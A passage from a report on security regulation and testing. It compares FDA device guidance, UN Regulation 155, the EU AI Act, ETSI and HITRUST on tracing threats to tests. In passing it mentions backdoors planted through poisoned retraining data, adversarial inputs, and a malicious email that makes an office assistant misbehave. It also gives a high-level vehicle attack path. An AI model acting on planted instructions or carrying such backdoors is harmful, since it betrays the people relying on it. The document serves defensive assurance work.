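### When only the model changes

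A manufacturer that modifies a device may have to apply to the FDA again, but it can submit less security evidence if the change is unlikely to affect security. The FDA's examples of such changes include new materials, a different sterilisation method and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". In these cases, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier monitoring plan, provide a component list, state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities, and say how it fixed earlier ones.

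The FDA says that changes which leave the architecture, software structure and connections unchanged "could" be unlikely to affect security. Requiring less evidence for such changes is sensible for a small correction to a formula but risky for a learned model. Retraining changes none of these things, yet it could add a backdoor from poisoned data or make the model memorise patients' records. Because the FDA says only "could", manufacturers are free to treat retraining as a change that needs full evidence, and they should do so.

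The FDA covered AI more directly in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. The draft lists threats such as data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to mislead a model. It was open for comment and not yet meant for use. In 2025, AAMI, a US organisation that develops medical device standards, added CR515, a consensus report on the security of machine-learning devices that offers expert advice but is not legally binding.

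### From threat analysis to vehicle tests

Vehicle makers face stricter rules under UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union and many other markets. Since July 2024 it has covered all new vehicles sold in the EU. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get the approval, it must assess the risks, take proportionate measures and test whether they work. An annex lists threats and pairs them with measures.

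The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. The regulation requires threat analysis, controls, testing and monitoring, but leaves much of the method to the manufacturer.

Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues, in *From TARA to Test*, point out that the regulation and the related industry standard lack detail on how to test. They propose generating test scenarios directly from the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) that manufacturers already have to do:

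1. A tool compares a diagram of the vehicle with a catalogue of known threats and lists the ones that apply.
2. For each threat, the tool records what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. If the result of one threat makes another possible, the tool joins them. The joined threats form an attack tree.
3. A set of rules labels each step in the tree with an action, such as a scan or an exploit.
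4. The labels along a path from an entry point to the attacker's goal form a test scenario.
5. Testers add the details of a particular vehicle, such as exploit code and message formats, to make the scenario runnable.

In mathematical terms, each step is a labelled transition from one state to another:

q₀ –σ₁→ q₁ –σ₂→ q₂ … –σₙ→ qₙ,

where q₀ is the starting point, qₙ is the attacker's goal and σ₁ to σₙ are the actions. The test scenario is the sequence σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ. The conditions recorded in step 2 also supply a test oracle, because they specify what should be true after each action if the attack is working.

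The researchers tried this on an ordinary car with an added Android entertainment system. The tool listed 103 threats, and they worked through one path to a false speed reading:

| Step in the attack | Actions in the test |
|---|---|
| Gain access to the entertainment system | Scan for a known Bluetooth weakness and exploit it |
| Take control of the system | Open a wireless hotspot and a debugging connection |
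| Falsify the dashboard | Send fake messages on the car's internal network |

This method links each test it produces to its threats from the start, so nobody has to reconstruct the link later. But the case study follows only one path in detail and does not report how many of the 103 threats led to runnable tests. A threat missing from the catalogue would also be missing from the tests. One run of a scenario would give weak evidence about a learned model, such as one that recognises road signs, because an attack might succeed only from some angles or in some light.

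Marksteiner and colleagues also use two ratings that were still being developed for the industry standard. One sets how thoroughly to test a security goal, and the other sets how strong a control should be. Their example of the second rating assigns a cryptographic hash to the lowest level, symmetric encryption to the middle level and asymmetric encryption to the highest. They warn that a fixed list of technologies could become outdated, so they suggest defining each level by the expertise, equipment and time an attacker would need, although that would make the ratings more subjective. R1 specifies its attacker in a similar way.

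### Rules written for AI

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements clearly cover T2 and T3. They probably cover T1 too, since a malicious email is an input designed to make the assistant misbehave.

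Other articles of the AI Act require risk management, testing, technical documentation and monitoring after release. Testing must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so a failure rate like the one in R1 suits the Act better than it suits the FDA's approach. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. But the Act does not explicitly require a provider to link each threat to a test, so a provider's risk analysis and tests could both be good but cover different threats.

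The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. The standard could therefore introduce the tracing that Article 15 lacks.

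ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, is voluntary and has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning, test the system before release and monitor it in use. As in the AI Act, these requirements are separate, so a company could meet each one without a table that connects them.

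HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare, introduced a certification for AI systems in late 2024. An outside assessor checks up to 44 AI-specific requirements as well as HITRUST's general ones, so the certificate is stronger evidence than a company's own checklist. But the requirements come from a general catalogue, and the assessor could confirm every one and still miss a threat like the print room's forwarding address.

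### Full chains and partial ones

Only some of these schemes connect threats to tests, and the strictest tracing rules are not always legally binding:

| Scheme | Legal status | How much of the chain it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Voluntary, unless a buyer or law demands a certificate | Full tracing from threats to tests at EAL3 and above, but little monitoring |
| FDA guidance | Advice | Threats, architecture, components and tests, with links between them, and a plan for monitoring |
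| Section 524B | Binding for cyber devices | Security processes, patches, a component list and a monitoring plan, without explicit links |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Risks, measures, tests and monitoring, with little detail on how to link them |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Risk management, security, testing and monitoring as separate duties |
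| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Threat analysis, testing and monitoring as separate provisions |
| HITRUST | Voluntary | A fixed catalogue of requirements that an assessor checks |

The FDA's guidance comes closest to the full chain, and UN Regulation 155 is the nearest binding equivalent. The Common Criteria have the most exact rules for the links, but they were designed for products that stay the same after evaluation. A certificate covers one configuration, and a manufacturer can make only minor changes without another evaluation. A company that replaced its language model every few months would struggle to keep a certificate that covered the model's behaviour.

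None of the binding rules in the table would normally apply to the office assistant, because it is not a medical device or a vehicle, and it is not high-risk under the AI Act if it only handles email. That would change if the company used it to rank job applicants, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Once the Act's high-risk duties applied, the company would have to give regulators its technical documentation on request, including the signed report showing that the assistant had failed R1.
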